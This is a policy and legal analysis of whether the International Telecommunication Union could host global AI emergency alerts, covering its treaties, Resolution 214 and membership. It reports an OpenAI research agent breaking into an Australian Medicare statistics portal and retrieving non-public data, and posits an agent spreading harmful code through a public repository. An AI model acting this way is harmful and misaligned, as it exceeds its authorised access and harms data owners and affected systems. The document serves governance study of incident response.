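# The International Telecommunication Union as a host for global AI emergency alerts

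## What is the ITU, and what would hosting AI emergency alerts require?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations specialized agency for telecommunications and digital technology. It is based in Geneva, and its 194 Member States include nearly every country in the world. European governments founded it in Paris in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, when clerks at many borders still had to write out each telegram and hand it across before it could be sent on. Its work has since expanded to cover telephones, radio and satellites. It took its present name in the 1930s and joined the UN system after the Second World War. The ITU operates no public network of its own. Much as in the telegraph era, its member governments agree on common technical rules, and national authorities and companies run the networks.

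The ITU's work falls into three Sectors, each with a permanent office (a "bureau") and an elected director. The Radiocommunication Sector manages the sharing of radio frequencies and satellite orbits under a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations. The Standardization Sector writes technical standards, which are voluntary unless a country puts them into its own law. The Development Sector helps poorer countries build networks and prepare for disasters and cyber incidents. According to ITU's *Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026), it helped 28 countries with national emergency telecommunication plans between 2022 and 2025. The number of countries with a national computer incident response team (CIRT), which receives reports of cyber incidents and helps handle them, rose from 109 in 2020 to 132 in 2024, though only some of that increase is due to the ITU.

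### Who decides what

The ITU's highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. It alone can amend the ITU's Constitution and Convention, the two treaties that set out its purposes and procedures. It also adopts the strategic and financial plans and elects the Secretary-General, the bureau directors and the members of the Council. The latest conference, PP-26, closed in Doha on 27 November 2026. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of the 194 Member States attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. AI standards were among the agreed priorities. The ITU's work on AI is based on Resolution 214, a decision of the Plenipotentiary Conference.

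A Council of 48 Member States governs the ITU between conferences. ITU (2026) summarizes that year's Council session, which lasted less than two weeks. The Council approved the operational plan for 2027 and allocated more than 11 million Swiss francs of savings, but it could only endorse the draft strategic plan and pass it on to the Doha conference. It also adopted a resolution on recent attacks on telecommunication infrastructure in Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, with a damage report due by 7 November. The Council can therefore take up a crisis, but the process takes about six months.

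The Secretary-General heads the ITU's staff, is its legal representative, and answers to the Council for the ITU's finances and administration. Neither the Secretary-General nor a bureau director can order a government or a company to do anything. More than a thousand companies, universities and other bodies also belong to the ITU. A company that joins as a Sector Member takes part in technical work but has no vote on treaties.

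### What counts as an AI emergency

For an alert system, an AI emergency is an incident that an AI system causes or worsens, and that is serious and fast-moving enough for other countries to need warning within hours or days.

Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and exceeds any single country's capacity to respond. The capacity condition makes sense for deciding when to send help but seems too strict for issuing a warning. A country that can fix a fault in its own hospitals over a weekend should still tell its neighbours that theirs may have it too. The article is right that a definition must cover cases where people only suspect that AI is involved. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that the first signs of an AI emergency would probably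 look like an ordinary outage or security failure. Proof that AI was involved might come after the damage.

An incident can also call for international coordination before any harm occurs. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for sorting incidents by whether they call for international coordination, information sharing or no international response. Three kinds of event automatically call for coordination, whether or not harm is confirmed: a model's assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the developer's control, and the developer's loss of control over a system. The precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which a state must report even a single case of smallpox. AI law,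 by contrast, mostly applies only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53, as the paper interprets it, treats the removal of weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows.

Gomez and colleagues then applied their criteria to ten real and constructed incidents. They classified five as needing international coordination and two as needing information sharing, and excluded three, including an alleged ricin plot. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events where AI's role was easy to identify, and worst on harm that builds up slowly, such as any harm to the roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who, by OpenAI's figures, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such harm may well be worse in total than a weekend-long spread of harmful code, but it doesn't need an immediate alert, and it falls outside the definition used here.

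### The five tasks of an alert function

A warning system has to receive a report, assess it, decide whether to warn, send the warning, and coordinate the response. An organisation that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at another, so it helps to consider them separately.

Receiving alerts requires somebody on duty, an address that every developer and government already knows, and a way to check that the sender is genuine. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named contact points at AI companies and at a government agency, with telephone lines open around the clock. A company would have 24 hours to send a short form describing what led up to the incident, its effects and the company's response. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity. Companies also have to be willing to report incidents.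 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) commends a principle in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Judging a report means working out whether it is true, whether AI played a part, how bad the harm could get and whether it will spread. This requires people who understand frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and evidence that is often stored on the developer's own servers. Gomez and colleagues found that even good criteria are of little use without agreed definitions and data.

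The decision to issue a warning is partly political. A false alarm damages the host's credibility, and a justified one may embarrass a powerful government or a trillion-dollar company. The WHO's Director-General can declare an international public health emergency after hearing from outside experts, but nobody has that power for AI. Global Biz Outlook recommends a common set of triggers and a severity scale, which would at least reduce disagreement over whether to issue a warning.

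Sending an alert requires a current list of recipients, a secure channel, a format that people can read quickly in several languages, and a fallback if the incident has damaged the usual networks. This is the task closest to the ITU's ordinary work.

Coordination means that somebody keeps track of who is doing what until the incident is over. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) advises governments to name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance. It cites the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 as cases where officials put their response networks together in the middle of the crisis. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), likewise finds that the organisations an incident affects share no agreed procedure, though a company may have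 its own framework. As a counter-example, the study cites Israeli and Jordanian responders, who developed a joint procedure for earthquakes and took part in a simulated earthquake together, despite having more reason than most neighbours to distrust each other.

A host need not do all five. In Early Warnings for All, a UN programme that aims to cover everyone on Earth with disaster warnings by 2027, four organisations divide the work. According to the ITU, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction leads on knowledge of risks, the World Meteorological Organization on detection and forecasting, the ITU on getting warnings out, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation on preparedness and response. In this programme, the ITU helps deliver warnings whose content others have judged.

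An AI alert system could copy that division, with the ITU delivering the warnings. But while nearly every country has weather forecasters, AI has no equivalent, so the ITU would have little to send. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) notes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, and that no shared infrastructure exists for reporting incidents across borders.

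### Private alerts and public warnings

An alert can be private or public. A private alert goes to a limited list of officials and technical teams, and may contain details that would help an attacker, such as how a break-in worked. A public warning goes to everyone, through phones, broadcasters and websites, and tells people what to do. National authorities normally issue public warnings, and they would be very unlikely to let an ITU office in Geneva text their citizens directly.

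A private alert requires governments to trust that the other recipients won't leak or exploit it. That trust would be hard to establish among 194 countries, several of which are one another's main adversaries in cyberspace. A public warning depends mainly on reach and clear wording. Most of the ITU's experience with warnings, including its part in Early Warnings for All, is with public ones, but most AI emergencies would probably begin with a private alert.

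### Why the question is live

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data but, according to the government, no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

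OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email until the following afternoon, a Friday. Staff began their first checks on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported.

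Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI had the breach on record, another four before it wrote to anyone in Australia, and a further nine days inside the Australian government. An international alert desk could not have shortened the first delay. It might have shortened the other two by giving OpenAI an obvious place to write to and sending the Australian government a message that staff would open at once. The case was also smaller than an AI emergency. Albanese called its direct implications minor, and no other country needed to hear of it within hours. It is good evidence that notification can fail even between a willing company and a friendly, well-organised government, but only indirect evidence about a crisis in forty countries.

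The Australian government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Companies would have to notify Australia, but the plan would not require anyone to notify other governments, such as those of New Zealand or Indonesia.

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He said more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day, he repeated the call for a framework at the Security Council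 and added common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A framework could easily provide for learning from past incidents but leave out warnings about current ones, which have to move faster.

### Has anyone proposed the ITU?

A search found no published proposal for the ITU to host AI emergency alerts. Its candidacy is inferred from its membership, its work on emergency telecommunications, its support for national CIRTs, and its AI activities, the best known of which is the annual AI for Good summit.

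Some proposals come close to having the ITU host AI emergency alerts. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper on India, suggests extending the ITU's existing mandate to support CIRTs so that it covers AI incidents beyond cybersecurity. A paper in *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024), from the ITU's academic conference, recommends "ITU-led" AI incident reporting. It argues that existing databases draw too heavily on a few rich countries, and calls for standard protocols that developing countries help to shape. Both papers deal with reporting, which informs research and regulation over months. Hill (2025), in *Call for AI Red Lines*, instead asked an ITU expert group to consider binding treaty provisions on AI in international telecommunication services.

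Writers who do consider emergencies tend to look elsewhere in the UN. Chatham House suggests that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* calls the UN "a natural anchor" but acknowledges that the UN's legitimacy may be waning, and it names no agency. These ideas need not exclude the ITU. The ITU says it already shares the secretariat of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance with the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, UNESCO and the Secretary-General's executive office.

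### A test case

An AI developer in California might find on a Friday evening that its agent has spread harmful code through a public software repository, an online library of components that programmers use in their own software. The code is already in systems in dozens of countries, and in Europe and Asia it is Saturday. The developer can see what its agent uploaded but can't identify everyone who installed it. Widely distributed software can do great damage even without AI or malice. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

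This looks like an easy case under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, since the developer has lost control of its agent and several countries must act at once to contain it. But the evidence on Friday evening might not meet the numerical thresholds that they cite from SB 53 (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage).

Each of the five tasks raises a difficult question for the ITU. Would the developer think to call it, and would anyone in Geneva answer at 4 a.m.? Who could tell from a developer's hurried description whether the code is a nuisance or a way into hospital networks? Who could authorize a warning before Monday, even if the developer's home government objected? Which officials in those dozens of countries would get the message, and would they believe it? Who would coordinate the repository's operator, the developer and the national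 teams? A reasonable standard for success is that, by the end of Saturday, a team on duty in each affected country has a message it can authenticate that names the component and explains how to remove it.

Even that would not reach the thousands of small firms that installed the component and are on no government's list. Someone eventually has to publish the component's name, and attackers can then look for machines that still run it.

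## Does the ITU's founding law give it authority over AI?

The ITU has a good legal claim to carry warnings about AI but a very poor one to judge AI systems. No article of its treaties settles either point. Its present Constitution, which governments adopted in Geneva in 1992, does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", "internet" or "cybersecurity". Anyone arguing for an AI role has to start from general clauses about telecommunication, which opponents can also cite.

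### The purposes and the definition

Article 1 of the ITU Constitution lists the organisation's purposes and its duties in achieving them. Most of the purposes concern cooperation between countries on telecommunications and help for poorer ones. A looser one is to promote a "broader approach" to telecommunication issues in the global information economy, by cooperating with other organisations. The most useful duty for an alert system is No. 17 (the treaty numbers its paragraphs), which requires the ITU to promote measures "for ensuring the safety of life through the cooperation of telecommunication services". That fits an alert system quite well, although "promote" suggests encouraging others to act more than running a service.

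An annex defines telecommunication as sending or receiving text, pictures, sound, signals or "intelligence of any nature" over a wire, by radio or light, or by any other electromagnetic means. "Intelligence" here is an old word for news or information and does not refer to machine intelligence. The definition is still broad enough to cover the harmful code in the test case, as it travels from the developer's agent to the repository and on to the hospitals, and the warning that follows.

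The ITU's founding law doesn't obviously cover computation. The processing a model does between receiving a prompt and sending an answer isn't transmission in any ordinary sense. Counting the signals that run by wire between chips in a data centre as telecommunication would be too broad, because it would make a pocket calculator a telecommunication system too.

Article 40 obliges international telecommunication services to give absolute priority to messages concerning safety of life, and to the World Health Organization's epidemic messages "of exceptional urgency". An alert about code that disables hospital equipment would plausibly qualify as a safety-of-life message, but one about stolen model weights might not, since nobody's life would be in danger yet. The WHO clause shows that governments were willing to write another agency's emergency messages into the ITU's basic treaty, but they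 evidently thought this needed explicit wording, and the treaty has none for AI.

Article 41 also gives government messages priority where practicable, if the sender asks for it. Eligible senders include heads of state, ministers, diplomats and the UN Secretary-General, but not the ITU's Secretary-General. A minister's warning about an AI system therefore has a better claim to priority than the same warning from the ITU.

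Article 35 is the closest thing in the Constitution to an alert function. It lets a country decide to suspend its international telecommunication service, provided that it immediately notifies every other Member State through the ITU's Secretary-General, who passes on the notice.

### Implied powers and speciality

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has given several opinions on how far an international organisation can go beyond the words of its treaty. The two most relevant to the ITU support different conclusions.

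In September 1948 an armed group in Jerusalem killed the UN's mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte. The UN wanted to know whether it could claim compensation from a state for harm to its staff, a power the UN Charter doesn't mention. The ICJ's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) found that it could. The UN sends people on dangerous missions, and they need protection to do the work. The court reasoned that the Charter gives the UN, by "necessary implication", the powers essential to its functions.

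The American judge Green Hackworth disagreed. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, he was "convinced" that there was no implied power to draw on. He thought the majority had assumed that the power was necessary. On his stricter view, an implied power must serve a power that the treaty expressly grants.

A lawyer for the ITU could use the majority's reasoning to argue that the ITU must promote safety of life through telecommunications, and that an alert channel is essential to this duty because harmful code can now reach dozens of countries overnight. The claim that the channel is essential is the weak step. An alert channel would clearly be useful, but the ITU has worked on safety of life for decades without one for AI, and governments could set one up elsewhere.

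The second opinion is less favorable to ITU authority over AI. In 1993 the WHO asked the ICJ whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution. The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) records that the judges refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. A UN agency may request an opinion only if it is authorized to ask, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO's request met the first two conditions but not the third.

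The reasoning rests on the principle of speciality, under which states create an organisation for particular purposes and limit its powers to those purposes. The ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) contrasts the UN, which has powers of general scope, with its specialized agencies, which have "sectorial powers". The WHO could deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health and help countries prepare for them. The legality of using the weapons was outside its powers because it made no difference to those effects. On the same day, the court answered a very similar question from the UN General Assembly, whose powers are general.

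The ITU is also a specialized agency, so nearly the same reasoning applies. It may address an AI incident's effects on telecommunications, and perhaps how telecommunications can limit the damage. The questions of whether a model is dangerous or its developer careless fall outside its sector.

The one real difference from the WHO's case is that no UN agency has the job of assessing frontier AI, whereas other parts of the UN already dealt with weapons when the court told the WHO to keep to health. An ITU role would therefore encroach less on other agencies' work, which makes it less objectionable politically. But the gap doesn't enlarge the ITU's powers, because no particular agency is entitled to fill it.

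A court is also unlikely to hear this question. Article 56 of the ITU Constitution leaves disputes over the Constitution's meaning to negotiation, diplomacy or arbitration, and an optional protocol on compulsory settlement applies only between the countries that joined it. In practice, the Member States decide at the Plenipotentiary Conference what the ITU may do. The doctrines matter mainly because a government that dislikes a proposal can cite them as a respectable reason to block it.

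### The five tasks under the Constitution

The ITU's legal case is strongest for sending warnings. This function fits the safety-of-life clause and the definition of telecommunication, and Article 35 already makes the Secretary-General a relay between governments. The subject of the message should hardly matter. The ITU helps deliver cyclone warnings without any authority over the weather, so by the same logic it could deliver a warning about an AI agent without any authority over AI. The remaining doubt is whether the word "promote" allows the ITU to run a channel or only to encourage others to build one. If it allows only encouragement, running a channel would require an implied power. That power would be modest and would serve a duty stated in the treaty, so it might satisfy even Hackworth's test.

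Authority to receive reports is a little harder to establish. No. 18 lets the ITU "collect and publish information concerning telecommunication matters". That would cover a report that an agent is spreading code through public networks, but not a report that a model has helped somebody design a pathogen, unless a conversation counts as a telecommunication matter just because it took place online. By that reading, every crime planned by telephone would count too. Since a duty officer could hardly refuse the pathogen report, the sensible arrangement would be to accept every report and forward those that other organizations should handle.

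However, the ITU could not make anyone report. Its Constitution binds Member States, which must impose it on the operating agencies they authorise to run international telecommunication services. An AI developer is not an operating agency merely because customers reach its models through the internet. A developer that also owns submarine cables may be one, but its duties as an operating agency would concern the cables.

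The ITU's founding law covers only part of the work of coordinating a response. Under Article 1, the ITU is to "harmonize the actions of Member States" and foster solidarity in technical assistance to developing countries. Helping a country restore its networks after an AI agent has brought them down clearly falls within this mandate. In the test case, though, somebody has to persuade the repository's operator to remove a component and the developer to shut off its agent, and neither the repository nor the agent is a telecommunication service. Under Article 50, the ITU should cooperate with international organisations with related interests, so it could support a response that another body leads.

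The decision to issue a warning poses a greater difficulty, because nobody at the ITU has the power to make it. The WHO's Director-General has such a power only because states agreed to the International Health Regulations, a separate binding instrument. A power to issue a warning over a government's objection would be hard to read into the ITU's founding treaty, whose preamble begins by "fully recognizing the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication".

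A rule modelled on Article 35 could avoid this problem. An affected Member State could decide to warn, and the ITU would have to pass the warning on. For example, Germany could trigger the alert if the code reached its hospitals first, even if the United States preferred to wait. This works only if some government knows about the incident and is willing to issue a warning. If the developer has told only its home government, and that government wants to keep the incident quiet, the ITU will have no warning to pass on.

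The ITU's case for authority is weakest when it comes to judging AI systems, a power that fails both doctrines. The power isn't essential, because another body could judge the systems while the ITU carried the message, as already happens with disaster warnings. It isn't within the ITU's speciality either, since deciding whether a developer has lost control of a model requires studying the model. When governments wanted expert judgement inside the ITU, they expressly provided for it, as with the Radio Regulations Board, whose elected members are "thoroughly qualified in the field of radiocommunications". They have made no similar provision for computer science.

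The ITU could still make some smaller judgements. It could check that a message came from the ministry named on it and was complete, because an unverified alert channel would be worse than none. It could also assess an incident's effect on networks. In the test case, it could confirm that the warning is genuine but could not say whether it is correct.

### What Resolution 214 permits

The Member States eventually set out what the ITU should do about AI in the operative part of *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*. "Within its mandate and core competencies", the ITU should continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and information and communication technologies (ICTs), and should foster an ecosystem of networks in which people can deploy AI. The Secretary-General is to focus on AI that makes networks more efficient and on networks that support AI.

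The resolution's opening condition applies to everything after it. "Mandate" refers to the Constitution, so the resolution adds no new legal power. "Core competencies" is narrower, so a government could accept that AI alerts fit the safety-of-life clause and still object that the ITU is not especially good at handling AI incidents.

The Constitution refers only to telecommunication, whereas the resolution uses the broader phrase "telecommunications/ICTs". Although AI is surely an information technology, the resolution treats AI and ICTs as separate things that help each other, and repeatedly refers to AI "in support of" telecommunications and ICTs. On that reading, the resolution does not cover all AI; it covers a tool that predicts network congestion, but not a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

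The resolution does not mention incidents, emergencies, risk or safety. Its closest provision is an instruction to share information and advice about the "opportunities and challenges" of deploying AI in support of telecommunications. On a generous reading, "challenges" could cover a bulletin about past incidents, but covering an overnight alert would require an even broader reading.

Much of this caution came from North America. In *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), Canada and the United States proposed a draft with a separate paragraph that would keep the ITU's AI work within its mandate and core competencies. The final text moved those words to the front, where they apply to the whole list. The draft also named the ITU's role in "building confidence and security in the use of ICTs", one of the goals of the World Summit on the Information Society,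 a UN summit of the 2000s. That wording would have been a convenient basis for work on AI incidents, but the final text refers to the summit's goals only in general terms.

The other source was *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs*, a 2022 draft from the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT), which brings together Europe's national regulators and ministries. Its title also uses the phrase "in support of". So neither the Americans nor the Europeans set out to make the ITU a general AI agency.

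The ITU's staff nevertheless do a lot of work on AI. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes an inventory of more than 100 AI activities, and more than 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in progress. Some of the work is directly about networks, but it also includes farming advice in Lesotho, AI clubs for schoolchildren in five African countries, and a course in which officials draft five-year AI governance plans. One study group is writing standards on security threats and identity management for AI agents, which is fairly close to the subject of an alert system.

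This record helps the case for a wider mandate, since courts consider how an organisation has behaved when they interpret its treaty. If the Member States have accepted farming advice as AI work related to telecommunications, excluding a warning seems too strict. However, the Secretary-General asked the Council only to note the report, not to endorse each item. An alert that names an American or Chinese company's model would also face much closer legal scrutiny than school clubs, which threaten nobody.

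### The standards and development resolutions

Two other conferences have since passed resolutions on AI. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), which directs the ITU's standards work, adopted Resolution 101 in New Delhi in 2024. The World Telecommunication Development Conference (WTDC), which directs the ITU's work to help poorer countries, adopted Resolution 91 in Baku in 2025. Both resolutions recognise the UN's inter-agency working group on AI, which the ITU and UNESCO lead.

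Resolution 91 was put together late in the conference. The conference ran from 17 to 28 November and drew representatives of 160 Member States, according to ITU's *WTDC-25 Provisional Final Report* (2025). The document page for ITU's *New resolution on AI Technologies in Telecommunication Development* (2025) shows a draft posted on 25 November and a revision the next day. Practical work has followed, and the ITU says its staff use AI to plan cheaper networks, teach courses, and run a chatbot that answers questions about telecommunication infrastructure.

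Neither Resolution 101 nor Resolution 91 can give the ITU authority that its Constitution does not. The Constitution requires decisions of the standards assembly and the development conference to conform to the ITU's two basic treaties. The standards assembly works through recommendations on technical, operating and tariff questions, and the development conference cannot produce a treaty. Resolution 101 is a natural basis for a standard format for AI alerts, and Resolution 91 for training the officials who would receive them, but running the alert service would need a decision by a higher ITU body.

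Some members have wanted the ITU to go further on AI safety. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's proposal, *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, called for a new resolution on standards for AI "safety and trustworthiness". A delegate from China led the work, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. Even this proposal covered only AI safety "in telecommunications/ICTs". Those who would like the ITU to do more seem to have adopted the boundary that the United States and Canada drew in 2022.

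### The fight over Resolution 214 in 2026

Governments reopened the resolution at PP-26 in Doha. In *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece for CircleID, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski counts six proposals to change it. They came from the United States, Australia, the African Telecommunication Union, CEPT, the Arab States, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls all but the American proposal "modest". The American proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

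The American text was posted late, on 25 October, 15 days before the conference opened, according to the document list in ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). The text was consistent with US policy elsewhere in the UN. AP (2026) reported that in February the United States and Paraguay had cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on AI.

The change of name could have had odd legal effects. Taken literally, a resolution on "super intelligence" has little to do with software that manages network traffic, which is most of what the ITU's engineers mean by AI. The prohibition would have mattered more, and its effect on alerts depends on what counts as supporting governance. Forwarding one government's message to another arguably doesn't count, but agreeing on severity levels, keeping a register of incidents or telling developers what to report almost certainly would.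 A host under that rule could have relayed messages and done little else, and any member that disliked an alert could have cited the prohibition to object to it.

The conference did agree on priorities for AI, which Gibson (2026) lists in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. The ITU is to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international standards and good practice that make ICTs more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work.

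The exact wording is not yet public because only authorised users can open the provisional Final Acts, which the ITU posted on 27 November, according to CircleID. Outsiders can't tell whether the phrase "within its mandate and core competencies" survived or whether any part of the American prohibition was included. The published priorities use the term "AI", which suggests that the new name was not adopted, and they do not mention AI incidents or alerts. The chair described the decisions as a consensus, so the text is unlikely to contain either a full ban on governance work or a broad new mandate for it.

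"Secure" is the most helpful new word for an alert system, since it is hard to promote secure use without hearing about security failures. Delegates also agreed, Gibson writes, to support "resilient, comprehensive emergency and disaster systems for all hazards", a priority that may be even more useful. An AI agent that shuts down hospitals is a hazard in the ordinary sense. The delegates were probably thinking of floods and earthquakes, since the same item also covers humanitarian assistance in disaster areas. But a proposal that presents AI alerts as another kind of emergency message would avoid the dispute over AI governance and rest on the ITU's strongest legal basis.

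### Amending the Constitution, or passing a resolution

The cleanest fix would be to amend Article 1 of the ITU Constitution by adding a sentence on warnings about AI emergencies. This would settle most of the argument above, but the amendment procedure in Article 55 is slow.

A Member State must submit a proposed amendment at least eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference. At the conference, two-thirds of all accredited delegations with the right to vote must approve it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If all 179 countries that came to Doha had held that right, the threshold would have been 120. The conference then combines its amendments into a single instrument, which each country must accept or reject as a whole. When the amendments take effect, they apply only among the countries that have already ratified them. An alert duty could therefore bind Norway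 and Kenya but not the United States or China, where the leading AI developers are.

Governments seem less willing than they once were to amend the ITU's founding law. The latest change marked in the text dates from 2010 and concerns how sharply a country may cut its financial contribution. The only comparable rewrite since then, the 2012 revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations, split the membership. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), dated eight months before PP-26 opened, asked for no change to the Constitution or Convention. The United States argued that members could change the ITU's policies "more effectively and efficiently" by revising resolutions. Seven months later, it tried to change policy this way by revising Resolution 214.

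A resolution needs no ratification and no two-thirds majority. The ITU has already used resolutions to expand into cybersecurity, although its Constitution doesn't contain the word. For alerts, the conference could instruct the Secretary-General to relay warnings at a Member State's request. It could also approve an agreement with whichever body does the judging, since Article 8 lets the conference conclude agreements with other international organisations.

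A resolution would be a weaker foundation, because it cannot oblige a company to report or a government to listen, and the next conference can reverse it. It also cannot authorise anything outside the treaty. In the WHO case, a majority of the agency's members had properly voted to put the nuclear question, but the judges held that following the correct procedure could not make up for a lack of power. A resolution would therefore be a safe basis for the ITU to carry warnings but a doubtful one for it to judge AI systems, however large the majority.

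The next ordinary conference is due in 2030. An extraordinary one could meet sooner if two-thirds of the Member States, or 130 governments, supported it. Willing countries could also sign a "special arrangement" among themselves under Article 42, with the Secretary-General keeping the official text. That article covers only telecommunication matters that "do not concern Member States in general", so it suits a group of thirty countries better than a global system. In the meantime, the Council can act only within the powers the conference has delegated to it. The wording agreed in Doha may determine whether the Council could approve even a trial of AI alerts before 2030.

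## What do near-universal membership and company members add?

Legal authority to carry a warning is of little use unless the ITU can reach both the governments that need it and the companies that would raise the alarm. Its formal reach is excellent. Its 194 Member States include the United States, China and Russia, and it describes itself as the only UN agency open to private-sector members.

The ITU's government membership is less distinctive than its company membership. The UN has 193 members, so an alert system run from almost anywhere in the UN could claim the same coverage. Broad membership also slows action. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules, she began by conceding that the UN "is always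 the sum of 193 member states".

Still, a small club of rich countries would do worse in the test case. Harmful code in a public repository can reach a hospital in Bolivia as easily as one in Germany, and the club would have nobody to call in Bolivia.

Both main AI powers also take an active part in the ITU. In November 2026 the United States and China each won a seat on the Council, and the American Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won a second term unopposed. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, calls the ITU the "one important international institution" in which Europe and the Trump administration are cooperating. This assessment may be a little optimistic, since Alexander is a former senior US official in this field and is pleased with the election result.

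### Whom the ITU can reach in each government

The ITU keeps a directory of its contacts in every government and publishes the changes. ITU's *Notification Issue No. 1700* (2026), from March, lists nine changes, including a new French economy minister and a new acting head of Madagascar's telecommunications regulator. The July notice from the ITU (2026) lists eight more, including Madagascar's minister for digital development. The ITU therefore already maintains a list that a new host would have to build from nothing.

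But the people on it are mostly ministers and heads of regulators. They won't answer at 4 a.m., and few of them run the team that would remove harmful code from a hospital's computers. A warning sent to a minister still has to pass through other parts of the government to reach that team.

ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) is an example of how the ITU uses its mailing list today. The circular letter, dated 5 June, invites all Member States, companies and universities to a meeting on 6 July. That month's notice is normal for diplomacy, but an emergency alert has to arrive within hours.

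Some delegations do include people closer to the problem. ITU's *Final List of Participants* (2026) lists ten American delegates at a January meeting of the group that advises the ITU on standards. Two gave email addresses at the National Security Agency and one at the US standards agency, NIST. But they came to discuss standards, and nothing suggests that the ITU could call them about an incident.

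### What a company may do, and what it owes

A Sector Member has real influence over technical work but almost none over policy. According to ITU's *Participation*, it can submit proposals, speak and serve as chair in its Sector's study groups, where specialists from companies and governments write most standards. At treaty-making conferences, including the Plenipotentiary Conference, it may watch and read the documents but may not speak or submit papers. Only three Sector Members from each Sector may watch Council meetings. Microsoft could therefore help write a message format for AI alerts, but could not speak when governments decided whether the ITU should send any.

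Companies can get round this by joining a national delegation. At the January meeting, one of Sweden's two delegates had an email address at Ericsson, the Swedish network equipment maker.

A large developer can easily afford to join the ITU. A full Sector Member pays 31,800 Swiss francs a year for the Radiocommunication Sector, the same for Standardization and 7,950 for Development, or 71,550 for all three. A company can instead become an Associate for 10,600 francs or less, which limits it to a single study group.

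A company owes the ITU very little in return for membership. Its main obligation is to pay the fee, although Article 2 of the ITU Constitution refers to the "well-defined rights and obligations" of Member States and Sector Members. Neither of the ITU's basic treaties requires a Sector Member to report incidents to the ITU.

Governments could try to require member companies to report failures, but companies can leave the ITU. The ITU's list of departures (2026) shows that Meta, Intel, Mozilla, Disney and the security-ratings firm BitSight left the Development Sector in 2025, when membership required only a modest fee and some staff time. A duty to report failures to 194 governments would give companies a much stronger reason to leave. An enforceable reporting duty would have to come from national law.

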